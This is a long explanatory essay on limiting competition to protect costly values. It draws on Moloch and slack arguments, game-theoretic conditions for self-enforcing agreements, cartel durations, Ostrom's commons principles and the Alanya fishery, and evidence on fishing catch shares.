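# Limiting competition on purpose to preserve costly values

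## What is slack, and why would competition remove it?

Limiting competition on purpose means restricting a contest so that the contestants can keep things that winning does not require. Governments do this when they cap a fishing fleet's catch or the length of the working week, and rival states do it when they agree to build fewer missiles. Economists and political theorists have long studied such limits. More speculatively, philosophers and economists who write about the far future ask whether similar limits could protect leisure, beauty or care for the weak over centuries or longer.

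Costly values are aims whose pursuit uses resources that a rival could put into growth, power or survival. Competitors can pursue them if they have slack, meaning resources or freedom they can use for something other than winning and still survive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who gave the word this use, defined it as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. *Another look at slack*, a short philosophical essay on that definition, points out that people can gain slack while every constraint stays in place. A law against sleeping under bridges applies to rich and poor alike, but it doesn't constrain someone with a house. Savings and alternatives protect people in the same way. Lifting a constraint can also leave people with less slack, because it may allow competitors to use what they had been holding back, and once some do, the rest must do the same.

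*Notes From Moloch*, a blogger's commentary on the subject, gives the example of a local school system that moved the start of its year from late August to early August so that pupils would have longer to prepare for the end-of-year standardised tests. The blogger expects other schools to follow to keep up. If they do, their relative scores will end up roughly where they began, and families will have lost the August holiday. This is a race to the bottom, a competition in which each party gives up something all of them value because the others do. If a state law had forbidden schools to open before September, repealing it would give every school a new freedom, but quite possibly they would all end up losing the August holiday.

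### A handicap of one percentage point

Costly values can come to make up a smaller share of a population's values even when nobody abandons them. This can happen through selection, the process by which types that grow or survive better make up a rising share of the whole. A small, steady difference in growth is enough for selection to occur.

Take two groups that start with equal resources. The first reinvests everything it can and grows at 3% a year. The second grows at 2%, because it spends the difference on music, or long holidays, or looking after people who will never repay the cost. After *t* years the second group's share of the total is

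1 / (1 + (1.03/1.02)^*t*).

The second group's share falls to 27% after one century, 12% after two, and roughly 0.75% after five, when the first group is about 131 times as rich. Yet the second group's wealth never shrank in absolute terms. After 500 years it is some 20,000 times richer than at the start, and each year it spends about 200 times its original wealth on the things it values.

A dwindling share is very different from extinction, and whether it matters depends on the circumstances. If the two groups live apart and leave each other alone, the slower-growing one seems to have little to complain about. But 0.75% is a weak position if they bid for the same land, vote in the same elections, or might one day fight. And if the total cannot grow, a falling share means a falling amount. The calculation also assumes that the growth gap lasts for five centuries and that nobody changes sides.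 Real groups copy one another and lose members to one another, which can slow or speed up the decline.

The standard historical case is the spread of farming, where the fixed stock was land. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes how it happened. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When they came into conflict with foragers over territory, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to make the choice. He presents this reading of the archaeology only as a plausible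 one.

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A strong defensive advantage could prevent this by making resources much easier to hold than to seize. Unlike the foragers, a group with this advantage would not need to worry about how fast its neighbours grow.

### What slows the race

If competition removes slack, it is puzzling that so much survives. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularized the problem in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He used Moloch, the name of a demon in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, for the system of incentives that traps everyone in it. Alexander gave four reasons why things have not already sunk to subsistence level.

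Alexander gave four reasons why competition has not removed everything people value. The first is that there are sometimes spare resources, so people can pursue art and philosophy without falling behind. The second is that physical limits give even a ruthless competitor some reason to stop short, since an owner who works slaves to exhaustion gets less out of them. The third is that some contests reward serving human wants, as when firms win by pleasing customers and politicians by pleasing voters. The fourth, and the only one he considered a good reason, is coordination, which includes governments as well as social codes, guilds, religions and friendships, all of which change people's incentives. He expected technology to weaken all four. Machines can overcome the limits of the body, for example, and an automated economy has less need to keep workers content.

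Several readers thought he had overstated the pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Perfect Competition*, accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except the quality on which people compete. But he argues that competition must be imperfect, because plenty of value remains. Economists' perfect competition requires identical products, free entry and exit, full knowledge and no transport costs, and no real market meets all of those conditions. He adds that systems that put too much pressure on their members tend to collapse, because people stop raising children and maintaining infrastructure, and then the system can't withstand a shock.

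*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, puts more weight on motives. It argues that people care somewhat about one another, and that even a little concern is enough to get them out of many traps. Many workers will also take an easier job at lower pay, so a firm that demands everything eventually runs out of recruits. The post is less convincing on values that neither buyers nor workers share. Alexander's example was a coffee plantation on the habitat of a rare bird. As long as customers still buy the coffee and workers still turn up, the bird is lost. The post replies that societies have property and laws for such cases. They do, but somebody has to pass and enforce those laws, so the answer still depends on coordination.

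These replies are strong for the present but weaker for the distant future. Mowshowitz concedes that the shocks might stop in a technologically advanced and nearly static world, and he regards that as a serious and separate problem.

In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that present abundance is a brief exception. Wealth per person has been rising only because income has grown faster than population, and income cannot grow forever. If it doubled every century, it would multiply by about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms to make anything from. Population can catch up, because although richer nations have had fewer children, some subgroups, such as the Hutterites, grow much faster than the rest. Over a long enough period, groups like that outgrow the economy and bring income per person down to near subsistence, "unless strong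 central controls prevent it". Hanson thinks these descendants will be basically happy, but they will lack the spare wealth that lets people today hold and act on values that do nothing for their survival.

I think the first half of this argument is very hard to refute. The second half also requires that large families keep producing children who want large families, and that nobody stops them.

Assadi gives a different reason to think the present is unusual. Technology has been changing too fast for any set of institutions to prove the fittest and crowd out the others. If technical change slows, there will be time for this selection to happen.

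### Slack that pays for itself

Alexander later gave a more hopeful account in his 2020 essay *Studies On Slack*. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals that can evolve an eye only in three steps, one part at a time. Each part makes an animal need 1% more food, and none is useful until all three are in place. Under intense competition, an animal with the first part always loses to its eyeless rivals, so eyes never appear. Where competition is weaker, some of these slightly unfit animals survive long enough for their descendants to evolve the other two parts, and an animal with a complete eye outcompetes everything around it. With no competition at all, eyes would not spread either, so the best long-run results come from an intermediate level of competition.

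His industrial example is Japan's car industry. After the Second World War, high tariffs gave Toyota and other Japanese carmakers time to develop their own methods, and American tariffs were low enough for the improved cars to sell in the United States.

No single animal or firm can give itself this kind of slack, because the one that eases off first loses. Alexander's solution is a second layer of competition. Universities compete for reputation and can bind their researchers by rules, so a university may offer tenure and let its staff attempt work that takes a decade. This requires shared rules and a way to punish those who break them.

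A commenter on the essay objected that providing slack is easier than directing it well. Evolution can wander in hundreds of thousands of directions, almost all of them useless, and a government that shelters companies indiscriminately will mostly shelter bad ones. Alexander's second essay also gives competitors a reason to protect only some slack, and not the slack that costly values most need. Tenure survives competition between groups if it produces better research. Care for people who will never produce anything gives a group no such advantage, so competition between groups would erode it just as competition between individuals does.

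### Rivals who would stop and rivals who would not

Whether anything can protect the rest depends on what the faster competitors want. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks *Meditations on Moloch* treats as one.

One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative. In Alexander's story of the fish farms, a thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm fits one, each earns $700. But a farm that fits a filter alone pays $300 to save itself $1, and a farm that switches its filter off while the others keep theirs on earns $999. Switching it off is defection, which means breaking a shared limit to gain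 an advantage over those who keep it.

All thousand owners prefer $700 to nothing, however bad the incentives are, so an agreement can solve the problem if the owners can detect defection and make it unprofitable. Carlsmith puts arms races and a wasteful race to settle space in the same class, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier to reach.

The other problem arises when the strategy-stealing assumption fails. This assumption, which Carlsmith takes from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that agents with good values can copy any winning strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only to make paperclips should at least keep pace, because both gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them.

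Carlsmith uses the name "locust" for an agent that wants to expand and consume for its own sake. If a locust replaced the paperclip maker as the utilitarian's rival, it might burn the whole of each galaxy it reached to travel 1% faster to the next. The utilitarian could keep up only by destroying what it came for. A paperclip maker would have the same problem, so it would gladly sign a pact against burning galaxies. A locust would refuse, because it wants to burn them and gains nothing from mutual restraint. The utilitarian therefore couldn't bargain with it, though a threat might hold it back.

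The two groups growing at 3% and 2% could illustrate either problem, because the arithmetic is the same in both. The faster group may save so much only because it fears falling behind, in which case both groups would welcome an agreement to slow down. Or it may simply like growing, in which case an agreement won't help.

Pure locusts may be rare, but Carlsmith lists milder ways for the assumption to fail. Some agents will lie or steal where others refuse to, some have vulnerable people to protect, and some gain speed by never reflecting on whether their aims are good. He also suspects that competition creates locusts, since an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an edge over one that values it as a means. Assadi argues that if competition changes what people want, a later generation that finally gains control over its future will choose according to those changed wants.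 Limits on competition that are introduced late may therefore preserve little of what people originally valued.

Carlsmith thinks the only way to deal with rivals who will not bargain is to constrain them, by preventing them from coming into existence or from growing strong enough to matter. This makes him uneasy, because whoever holds the power to constrain may use it badly, and suppressing every dangerous competitor may also suppress learning and experiment. He is also unsure that a world of locusts would be worthless, since the locusts would have to be highly intelligent and might well be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of constraint.

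That leaves agreements, laws and a dominant authority, which differ in whose consent they require. An agreement needs the consent of every competitor it covers, and it lasts only while they prefer keeping it to breaking it. A law can bind competitors who never consented, but it applies only within the borders of the government that enforces it, and governments also compete with each other. A dominant authority would have no rivals beyond its reach, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. One example is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single highest decision-maker.

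## When can rivals keep an agreement to hold back?

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it, even without an outside authority, given how the others will respond to a breach. Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to work out when such agreements are possible. Two rivals each choose whether to hold back or compete as hard as they can. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both compete, each gets 1. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and its rival gets 5.

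If the rivals play only once, both compete. Competing yields 5 instead of 3 against a rival who holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against a rival who competes. Each ends up with 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Promising beforehand to hold back doesn't change this, because each rival gains by breaking the promise.

Repetition can change the answer. Suppose the rivals meet again and again, with no known last round, and each holds back until the other defects, then competes forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the agreement is worth

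3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

Defecting brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns the comparison into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when δ ≥ 0.5. The defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, and at δ = 0.5 those later losses are together worth 2 today. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the contest will end. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, δ can't exceed 0.9.

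This condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two rivals who each expect the other to compete will go on competing, however patient they are. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission on how firms sustain high prices, notes that theory offers little guidance on which possible outcome an industry will reach.

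### Slow detection

So far the victim has noticed the breach at once and responded in the next round. Suppose instead that the defector gets *k* rounds of cheating before the other side finds out. It collects 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after that. The same calculation now gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^*k*, so the condition becomes

δ^*k* ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.5^(1/*k*).

The threshold rises from 0.5 when *k* is 1 to 0.71 when it is 2, 0.87 when it is 5 and about 0.93 when it is 10. The victim has to discover the cheating before the weight the defector gives to future payoffs falls by half. If a round is a year and the parties discount the future at an interest rate, the agreement can survive a one-year delay at any rate up to 100%, but a ten-year delay only at rates up to about 7%. Rivals who can't make each other more patient may therefore still save an agreement by inspecting more often.

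### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Restraint is usually harder with more parties. When *n* firms share a market at a high price, each gets 1/*n* of the profit, but a firm that undercuts the others takes all of it for one round. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the threshold is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Large groups of states negotiating a treaty have a similar problem.

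When there are many rivals, a threat to punish a breach can also be hard to believe. In Alexander's example of a thousand fish farms, an owner who alone switches off a filter earns $999 a month instead of $700. If all the others responded by switching theirs off for good, profits would fall to zero, so a δ of only about 0.3 would be enough to deter the breach. But the others seem unlikely to do this, because one polluter costs each of them $1 a month, and punishing it would mean giving up the $699 they each still earn.

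The two-player game has a milder version of this weakness. After a breach, permanent retaliation leaves both sides with 1 a round when they could have 3, so both would gain by forgiving and starting again. A party that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. This is why Ivaldi and colleagues require retaliation to be severe enough to deter cheating and in the interest of those who carry it out.

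Rivals can keep an agreement more easily if an offender has to compensate the victim. Suppose that after a breach the offender must hold back for one round while the victim competes, and then both hold back again. The victim gets 5 in that round, so it has no reason to call off the punishment. The offender gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 a round later, which is enough to deter cheating if δ is at least two thirds.

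All of this assumes that the parties can tell when someone has cheated. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output and raise prices, are fundamentally unstable because members secretly cut their prices until a price war breaks out. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) explains that Edward Green and Robert Porter interpreted these price wars differently in 1984. In Green and Porter's model, firms can't observe one another's output, so when the price falls, they can't tell whether someone has cheated or customers are simply buying less. If they ignored every fall, cheating would go unpunished, so they respond to a large enough fall with a price war and later go back to colluding. The threat of a price war deters cheating, but price wars still break out from time to time even though nobody has cheated.

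Permanent retaliation is a poor rule when rivals can mistakenly conclude that someone has cheated. If one round in twenty produces a false alarm, the agreement will last only twenty rounds on average, even if no one cheats. Temporary retaliation lets the agreement survive these mistakes, but the lighter punishment also deters cheating less.

### Shifts in power

Rivals sometimes fail to reach an agreement that would leave both better off. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons why even perfectly rational parties can fail this way. The first is asymmetric information. Two states that agreed on each side's chance of winning a war could divide what they would fight over in proportion to those chances and avoid the war. But each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and proving them may give away an advantage. For example, the United States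 might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing information that would make them easier to destroy.

The second is a commitment problem, which arises when a party can't guarantee that it will keep an agreement later. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so it takes 60% of the disputed resources. Those resources make it stronger, and nothing prevents it from making new demands later. The other country can foresee this and may prefer to fight now. The same problem can arise without a transfer if one side grows faster than the other.

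Assadi discusses some possible remedies. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty put large sums in escrow as security for their compliance. In the game above, the risk of losing a deposit worth more than 2 would restrain even a party that cared nothing about the next round, provided the other side would catch any cheating immediately. Deposits are less useful when the gain from cheating is larger than any deposit the parties can afford. More speculatively, rivals could together build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement automatically, but they would then have to trust the joint engineering. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to hide a flaw in software for inspecting dismantled nuclear warheads. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could have taken credit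 for destroying weapons it still had.

The most serious case is a single defection large enough to remove the punisher. Suppose a defection has a probability *q* of disabling the rival for good, after which the defector goes on collecting 5 every round. The condition for restraint becomes

δ(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.5.

If a party has a one-in-four chance of removing its rival, δ must be at least 0.67 for the agreement to hold. If the chance is one in two, no party will keep the agreement, however patient it is, because a more patient party also puts more value on a future without a rival.

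Selection makes this worse when there are many rivals. If some parties win outright by breaking agreements, the survivors will increasingly be parties of that kind. Retaliation deters only if the retaliator survives and the defector cares about the loss. Slow detection can weaken the retaliator. A group that secretly grows at 3% a year while its partner keeps to 2% will be about 10% richer than its partner after ten years, which probably leaves the partner able to respond. After a century it will be 2.7 times as rich. One of Carlsmith's locusts would not care about the loss, so ending the restraint would not punish it at any value of δ.

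### How long cartels last

Cartels are useful evidence of how long rivals can keep an agreement to hold back, though they do so to raise prices at their customers' expense, not to preserve costly values. Their members have to restrain one another, and courts won't enforce the agreement where cartels are illegal. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed a wide range of studies and found that the average cartel lasted about five years. Many collapsed in less than a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted for decades.

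Cartels failed most often because of entry by outsiders and bargaining problems, and only occasionally because of cheating. High prices attract new firms that aren't part of the agreement, and when costs or demand change, the members have to agree on new terms. Bargaining sometimes gets easier as a cartel gains experience, and in some industries each new cartel lasts longer than the one before. But entry becomes more likely over time, since outsiders have longer to respond.

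The successful cartels also relied less on retaliation than the simple theory suggests. They set up joint sales agencies or reported regularly to one another to discourage cheating without expensive price wars. Executives often set the policy and left monitoring and day-to-day negotiation to lower-level managers. A later statistical study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to. Punishment may have caused some of these breakups, but it may also have been a sign that a cartel was already in trouble. Changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, as the theory predicts, but market interest rates had no significant effect.

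These figures come from an unusual sample. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates suggest that authorities uncover only 10% to 33% of cartels, and nobody knows whether the hidden ones last longer. Governments also cut some cartels short. In the 2011 study, cartels became more likely to end after 1995, when competition authorities stepped up their efforts against international cartels. An agreement that governments supported might last longer than five years. But it would have to last far longer to protect anything for centuries, and even a 50% chance of surviving one century requires the risk of failure to stay below about 0.7% a year. The agreement would also have to bind every newcomer, which cartels often failed to do.

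### The fishing spots of Alanya

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a pasture or fishery can sometimes protect it by making and enforcing their own rules. Many analysts had long thought that they would ruin it unless a state took charge or someone divided it into private property. Ostrom modelled the problem as a game in which herders negotiate a contract and pay for its enforcement. They will accept the contract if each herder's share of the cost is smaller than their gain from cooperating, which would be 2 a round in the prisoner's dilemma above.

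One of her examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya, Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. By the early 1970s they were competing for the best spots and sometimes fighting over them. About half the fishers belonged to the local cooperative, whose members then spent more than ten years trying different ways to share the spots before they settled on a system.

Each September the fishers list everyone who holds a license and every usable spot, choosing spots far enough apart that one net won't block the fish from the next. They draw lots for their starting spots. From September to January each boat moves one spot east every day, and from January to May it moves one spot west every day, because the fish reverse their migration. This rotation gives everyone the same chance at the best spots.

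The rotation also makes cheating easy to detect. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early in the morning, so anyone who tries to take the spot will meet the person with the most reason to object. The other fishers will support that person because they want their own turns respected. They have settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. In the model's terms, the detection delay is a few hours and the next round is the following day.

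Assadi is mostly right to cite Alanya as a case where no outside power was needed, but Ostrom points out that national law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and that the fishers deposited their signed list with the mayor and the gendarmerie every year. SES Library's case file, *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, describes the rules as not legally binding and adds that fishers sometimes backed them with threats of violence. The number of fishing spots changed with the fleet, from 34 for 37 boats in 1983 to 37 for 40 boats in 1985. The case file reports that no later account of how the system fared could be found.

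Kaivanto (2018) studied several fishing communities that assign spots by lottery, including Alanya, and argues that where some spots are much better than others, a lottery needs some further feature to be self-enforcing. Daily rotation probably helps in Alanya, since a fisher with a poor spot today will have a better one soon.

### Testing Ostrom's principles

Ostrom compared long-lived systems, such as Swiss and Japanese pastures and Spanish irrigation works, with systems that had failed, including other fisheries in Turkey (Acheson 2011). The successful systems shared no particular rule, so she looked for more general features and proposed eight design principles.

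Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 later studies. They split three of the principles in two and recorded whether each one was present in each of 77 cases, and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Few cases had information on every principle, so the totals in the table vary.

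| Design principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Active monitoring | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
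| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that start small and increase | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government respects users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Local bodies nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle was associated with success, most strongly the use of monitors who answer to the users. Where people break rules by mistake or in a bad year, penalties that start small make more sense than the simple model's permanent retaliation.

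The counts don't prove that the principles cause success. A community that gets on well may find it easy both to monitor its forest and to look after it. Causation can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Some critics find the principles too rigid. Herders in the Sahel manage with overlapping territories and negotiate access as they go, and a study in Zimbabwe described villagers who would rather spend time reaching consensus than impose penalties.

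Comparisons with state management further support Ostrom's basic claim. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compares irrigation systems that farmers in Nepal built from mud, stone and trees with government systems built from concrete and steel. At the far end of the channels, where water is hardest to get, the farmers' systems supported the equivalent of 2.4 full seasons of crops a year, compared with 1.8 for the government's.

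### From fishing villages to rival states

Most of the successes had advantages that global rivals lack. The users lived in one country, depended on the resource for their living, and could easily watch one another. A fisher in Alanya who took someone else's spot gained a day's catch, not enough to drive the other 99 out of business. The users also had a government above them to recognise their rules, which rival states do not.

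Ostrom and colleagues list further difficulties at the global level. There are far more people to organise, and they have less in common. Environmental problems interact in complicated ways, and change comes so fast that past lessons go out of date. Treaties need each country's consent, so a government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. People who ruined a local resource could sometimes move to another, but there is only one Earth, so learning to manage it through a decade of trial and error, as Alanya did, would be dangerous.

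*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that cooperation follows the same underlying logic locally and globally, so similar principles should help it succeed. *Design Principles for Global Commons* agrees that much of Ostrom's list carries over, but argues that it needs changes for global resources and the risks of new technologies. States have sometimes succeeded, as in Assadi's example of their campaign to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The similar logic is a good reason to expect that agreements between states can work. It is weaker evidence of how often they will, because the same condition is much harder to meet when detection takes years and one breach might be decisive.

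Local rules can also fail well below a global scale. The Alanya system controls where people fish but not how much they catch. According to *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), local rules about how to fish break down in most modern commercial fisheries under pressure from national and international markets, and those fisheries need a cap on the catch itself.

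## Do fishing quotas stop the race for fish?

A cap on the total catch can protect the fish, but it doesn't stop fishers from racing one another, and it may make them race harder. Dividing the cap into individual shares usually slows the race, at least where one government can enforce the shares. Governments that have to divide a stock among themselves have had much more trouble.

### Where the surplus goes

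The economist H. Scott Gordon explained in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) why fishers working rich waters often stayed poor. If anyone may fish, new boats keep arriving until the profit is gone. The biologist Garrett Hardin made similar reasoning famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of herders who keep adding cattle to a shared pasture.

Suppose a boat costs $20,000 a year to run, including its crew's wages. Every extra boat leaves fewer fish for the rest, so suppose also that with *N* boats, each one lands fish worth (100 − *N*) thousand dollars a year. Each boat then makes a profit of (80 − *N*) thousand dollars a year.

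With 40 boats, each makes a profit of $40,000, and the total of $1.6 million is the most this fishery can yield. But a 41st boat would still make $39,000, so somebody buys one. The new boat reduces the profit of each of the other 40 by $1,000, which leaves the fishery as a whole slightly worse off, but its owner doesn't bear the others' losses. Boats keep coming until there are 80, each landing $20,000 worth of fish and making no profit. Together they land $1.6 million worth of fish, down from $2.4 million with 40 boats.

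The lost profit was slack that the fishery's owners could have spent on safer boats or shorter days. Under open access, it went into extra boats instead.

Now suppose the government caps the catch at the $2.4 million that 40 boats would land. The cap protects the fish, but 40 boats would still make $40,000 each, so others still want to join. Boats keep joining until there are 120, more than there were without a cap, and each boat's share of the $2.4 million only covers its costs. If 40 boats needed 120 days to catch the limit, 120 boats need only 40 days, and each owner has a reason to buy a bigger engine to get to the fish first.

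### Halibut in a day

The United States and Canada have managed Pacific halibut together under a treaty since 1923, and their joint commission limits the catch. In Alaska, managers closed the season once they thought the fleet had reached the limit. As more boats joined, the season on the main grounds shrank, and by the early 1990s it was down to two or three openings a year of about 24 hours each.

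Crews fished through the night and in bad weather, because a day in port could cost them a large part of the year's income. Some cut loose gear they had no time to haul in, and the abandoned gear went on killing fish. Processors received most of the year's catch in a few days and had to freeze it.

In 1995 Alaska's halibut fishery switched to individual quotas, which gave each holder a fraction of the annual catch limit. The season grew to about eight months, and the number of vessels landing halibut fell from roughly 3,400 in 1994 to about 2,000 in 1995. British Columbia had made the same change in 1991, after its season fell to six days. *The Effects of Individual Vessel Quotas in the British Columbia Halibut Fishery* (Casey et al., 1995) found that the share of the catch sold fresh rose from 42% to 94%.

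The quotas gave fishers more time and a better price for their fish, but they did much less for the halibut. The commission had already been limiting the catch, and the spawning stock later declined for more than a decade, largely because the fish were growing more slowly.

### Why a share changes behaviour

A catch share is a right to a fixed fraction of each year's limit. In the example above, the government could give each of the original 40 boats one fortieth. A faster engine would then raise an owner's costs without bringing in more fish, and a newcomer would have to buy a share from someone willing to leave. Owners could wait for calm weather or a good price.

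Shares also give their owners some interest in the future of the stock, because a share of a growing fishery is worth more. Owners therefore have good reason to support a sensible catch limit. But they have little reason to obey it when nobody is watching, because an owner who secretly takes an extra $1,000 worth of fish keeps all of it and bears only about a fortieth of the damage. Catch shares mainly remove the race within the limit, and somebody still has to set and enforce the limit.

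There is good evidence that catch shares slow the race for fish. In *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) paired each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not, and compared how evenly the two spread their landings over the year, before and after the change. On average, landings became more spread out after fisheries adopted catch shares. The pairing matters because changes in weather, fuel prices or demand might have lengthened seasons anyway, but would probably have affected the comparison fisheries too.

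Longer seasons also seem to make fishing safer. In *The Effect of Rights-Based Fisheries Management on Risk Taking and Fishing Safety*, Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016) estimated that catch shares reduced the rate of fishing on days with high winds by 79% in a fishery on the American west coast. Crews stayed in port voluntarily because nobody else could take their fish while they waited.

### Do shares save the fish?

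The best-known evidence that quotas stop the race for fish comes from *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008). The researchers used catch records from 1950 to 2003 for 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had adopted tradable individual quotas by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its highest recorded catch. In 2003, the share of fisheries in collapse was about half as large among those with quotas as among the rest. The researchers estimated that if every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003, compared with the actual 27% or so.

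Most of those 121 fisheries were in countries such as Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, which had good data and working enforcement and might have looked after their fish under other rules too. Costello and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing similar fisheries and following individual fisheries over time, and they still found a benefit. But these methods can't fully account for unrecorded differences, such as how much a government cared about the stock. Catch is also a crude measure of collapse, since it falls when a government closes a fishery to let it recover.

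Quotas also come with a cap on the total catch, which many of the other fisheries lacked. *Can Catch Share Fisheries Better Track Management Targets?* (Melnychuk et al., 2012) separated the effect of the cap from that of dividing it into shares by comparing 345 stocks. Fishers overexploited 41% of the stocks where managers limited only effort, for example by restricting days at sea, compared with 13% under a cap for the whole fleet and 9% under catch shares. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the cap. Neither caps nor shares had a detectable effect on the size of the stocks, and a stock's region explained more than its form of management did.

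Essington had reached a similar conclusion in *Ecological Indicators Display Reduced Variation in North American Catch Share Fisheries* (2010), which covered 15 programmes. On average, stock size and fishing pressure did not change significantly when catch shares began. But fishers discarded less, and landings and fishing pressure varied less from year to year. This steadiness is useful because a fleet that regularly overshoots its limit can damage a stock even if its average catch is reasonable. It is still a smaller benefit than the one Costello and colleagues reported.

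More recent global figures fit this reading. In its *Review of the State of World Marine Fishery Resources* (2025), the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization judged 64.5% of the 2,570 stocks it assessed to be sustainably fished. The figure was 92.7% in the north-east Pacific, which includes Alaska, but about 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, where governments have relied heavily on effort limits. The comparison is rough because many more countries share the Mediterranean, and several of them have little money for science or enforcement.

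### Discards and false reports

Quotas limit only the catch that is recorded, and fishers can sometimes change what is recorded. A crew may throw small fish overboard to save its quota for larger, more valuable ones. A crew that catches a species for which it has no quota may discard it or report it as another species.

Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fishing fleets in the United States, evaded quotas by misreporting his catch. New England had introduced a form of catch shares for cod and similar fish in 2010, and quota for some species was scarce. Rafael reported those species as haddock, for which he had plenty of quota, and sold some of the fish for cash. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to misreporting more than 780,000 pounds of fish. He also owned the business that bought his boats' catches, so the buyer's records were not an independent check on the seller's.

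Cameras make cheating harder. After New Zealand put them on its first 127 inshore vessels, the fisheries ministry found in 2024 that the volume of fish those vessels reported discarding had risen by 46%. Reported dolphin captures rose almost sevenfold. Crews had probably been under-reporting both, since it seems unlikely that they began discarding more fish and catching more dolphins just as the cameras arrived. This casts some doubt on evaluations that rely on fishers' own reports, including those that found fewer discards under catch shares.

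Someone also has to pay for monitoring. American law lets the government recover management and enforcement costs from quota holders, up to 3% of the landed value of the catch. A human observer can cost around $700 a day, which a large trawler can afford much more easily than a small boat.

### Who keeps the surplus

Catch shares are partly meant to reduce the number of boats, because most of the savings come from boats that no longer go out. But who owns the shares afterwards also matters. Governments usually gave them to existing boat owners in proportion to their past catches. Deckhands usually received nothing, even if they had worked in the fishery for decades.

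Later generations may not benefit either. In the example above, a share that yields $40,000 a year in profit would sell for about $800,000 if investors expected a 5% return. A young fisher who borrowed that sum at 5% would pay the entire $40,000 in interest. The race would still be over, and the newcomer could still stay in port during a storm, but the financial slack would have gone to whoever first received the share.

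Iceland had extended tradable quotas to nearly all its fisheries by 1991, and the largest companies soon bought up much of the quota. The anthropologists Gísli Pálsson and Agnar Helgason found in *Figuring Fish and Measuring Men* (1995) that the biggest holders' share of the cod quota rose from about a quarter in 1984 to about half in 1994. Coastal towns could lose most of their fishing when a single local company sold out. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that Iceland had discriminated against two fishermen, who had to buy or rent quota from earlier recipients who had got it for free. Iceland now limits any one company to 12% of the total quota value and charges a fee for using the resource. In July 2025, after a long filibuster, its parliament voted to raise that fee.

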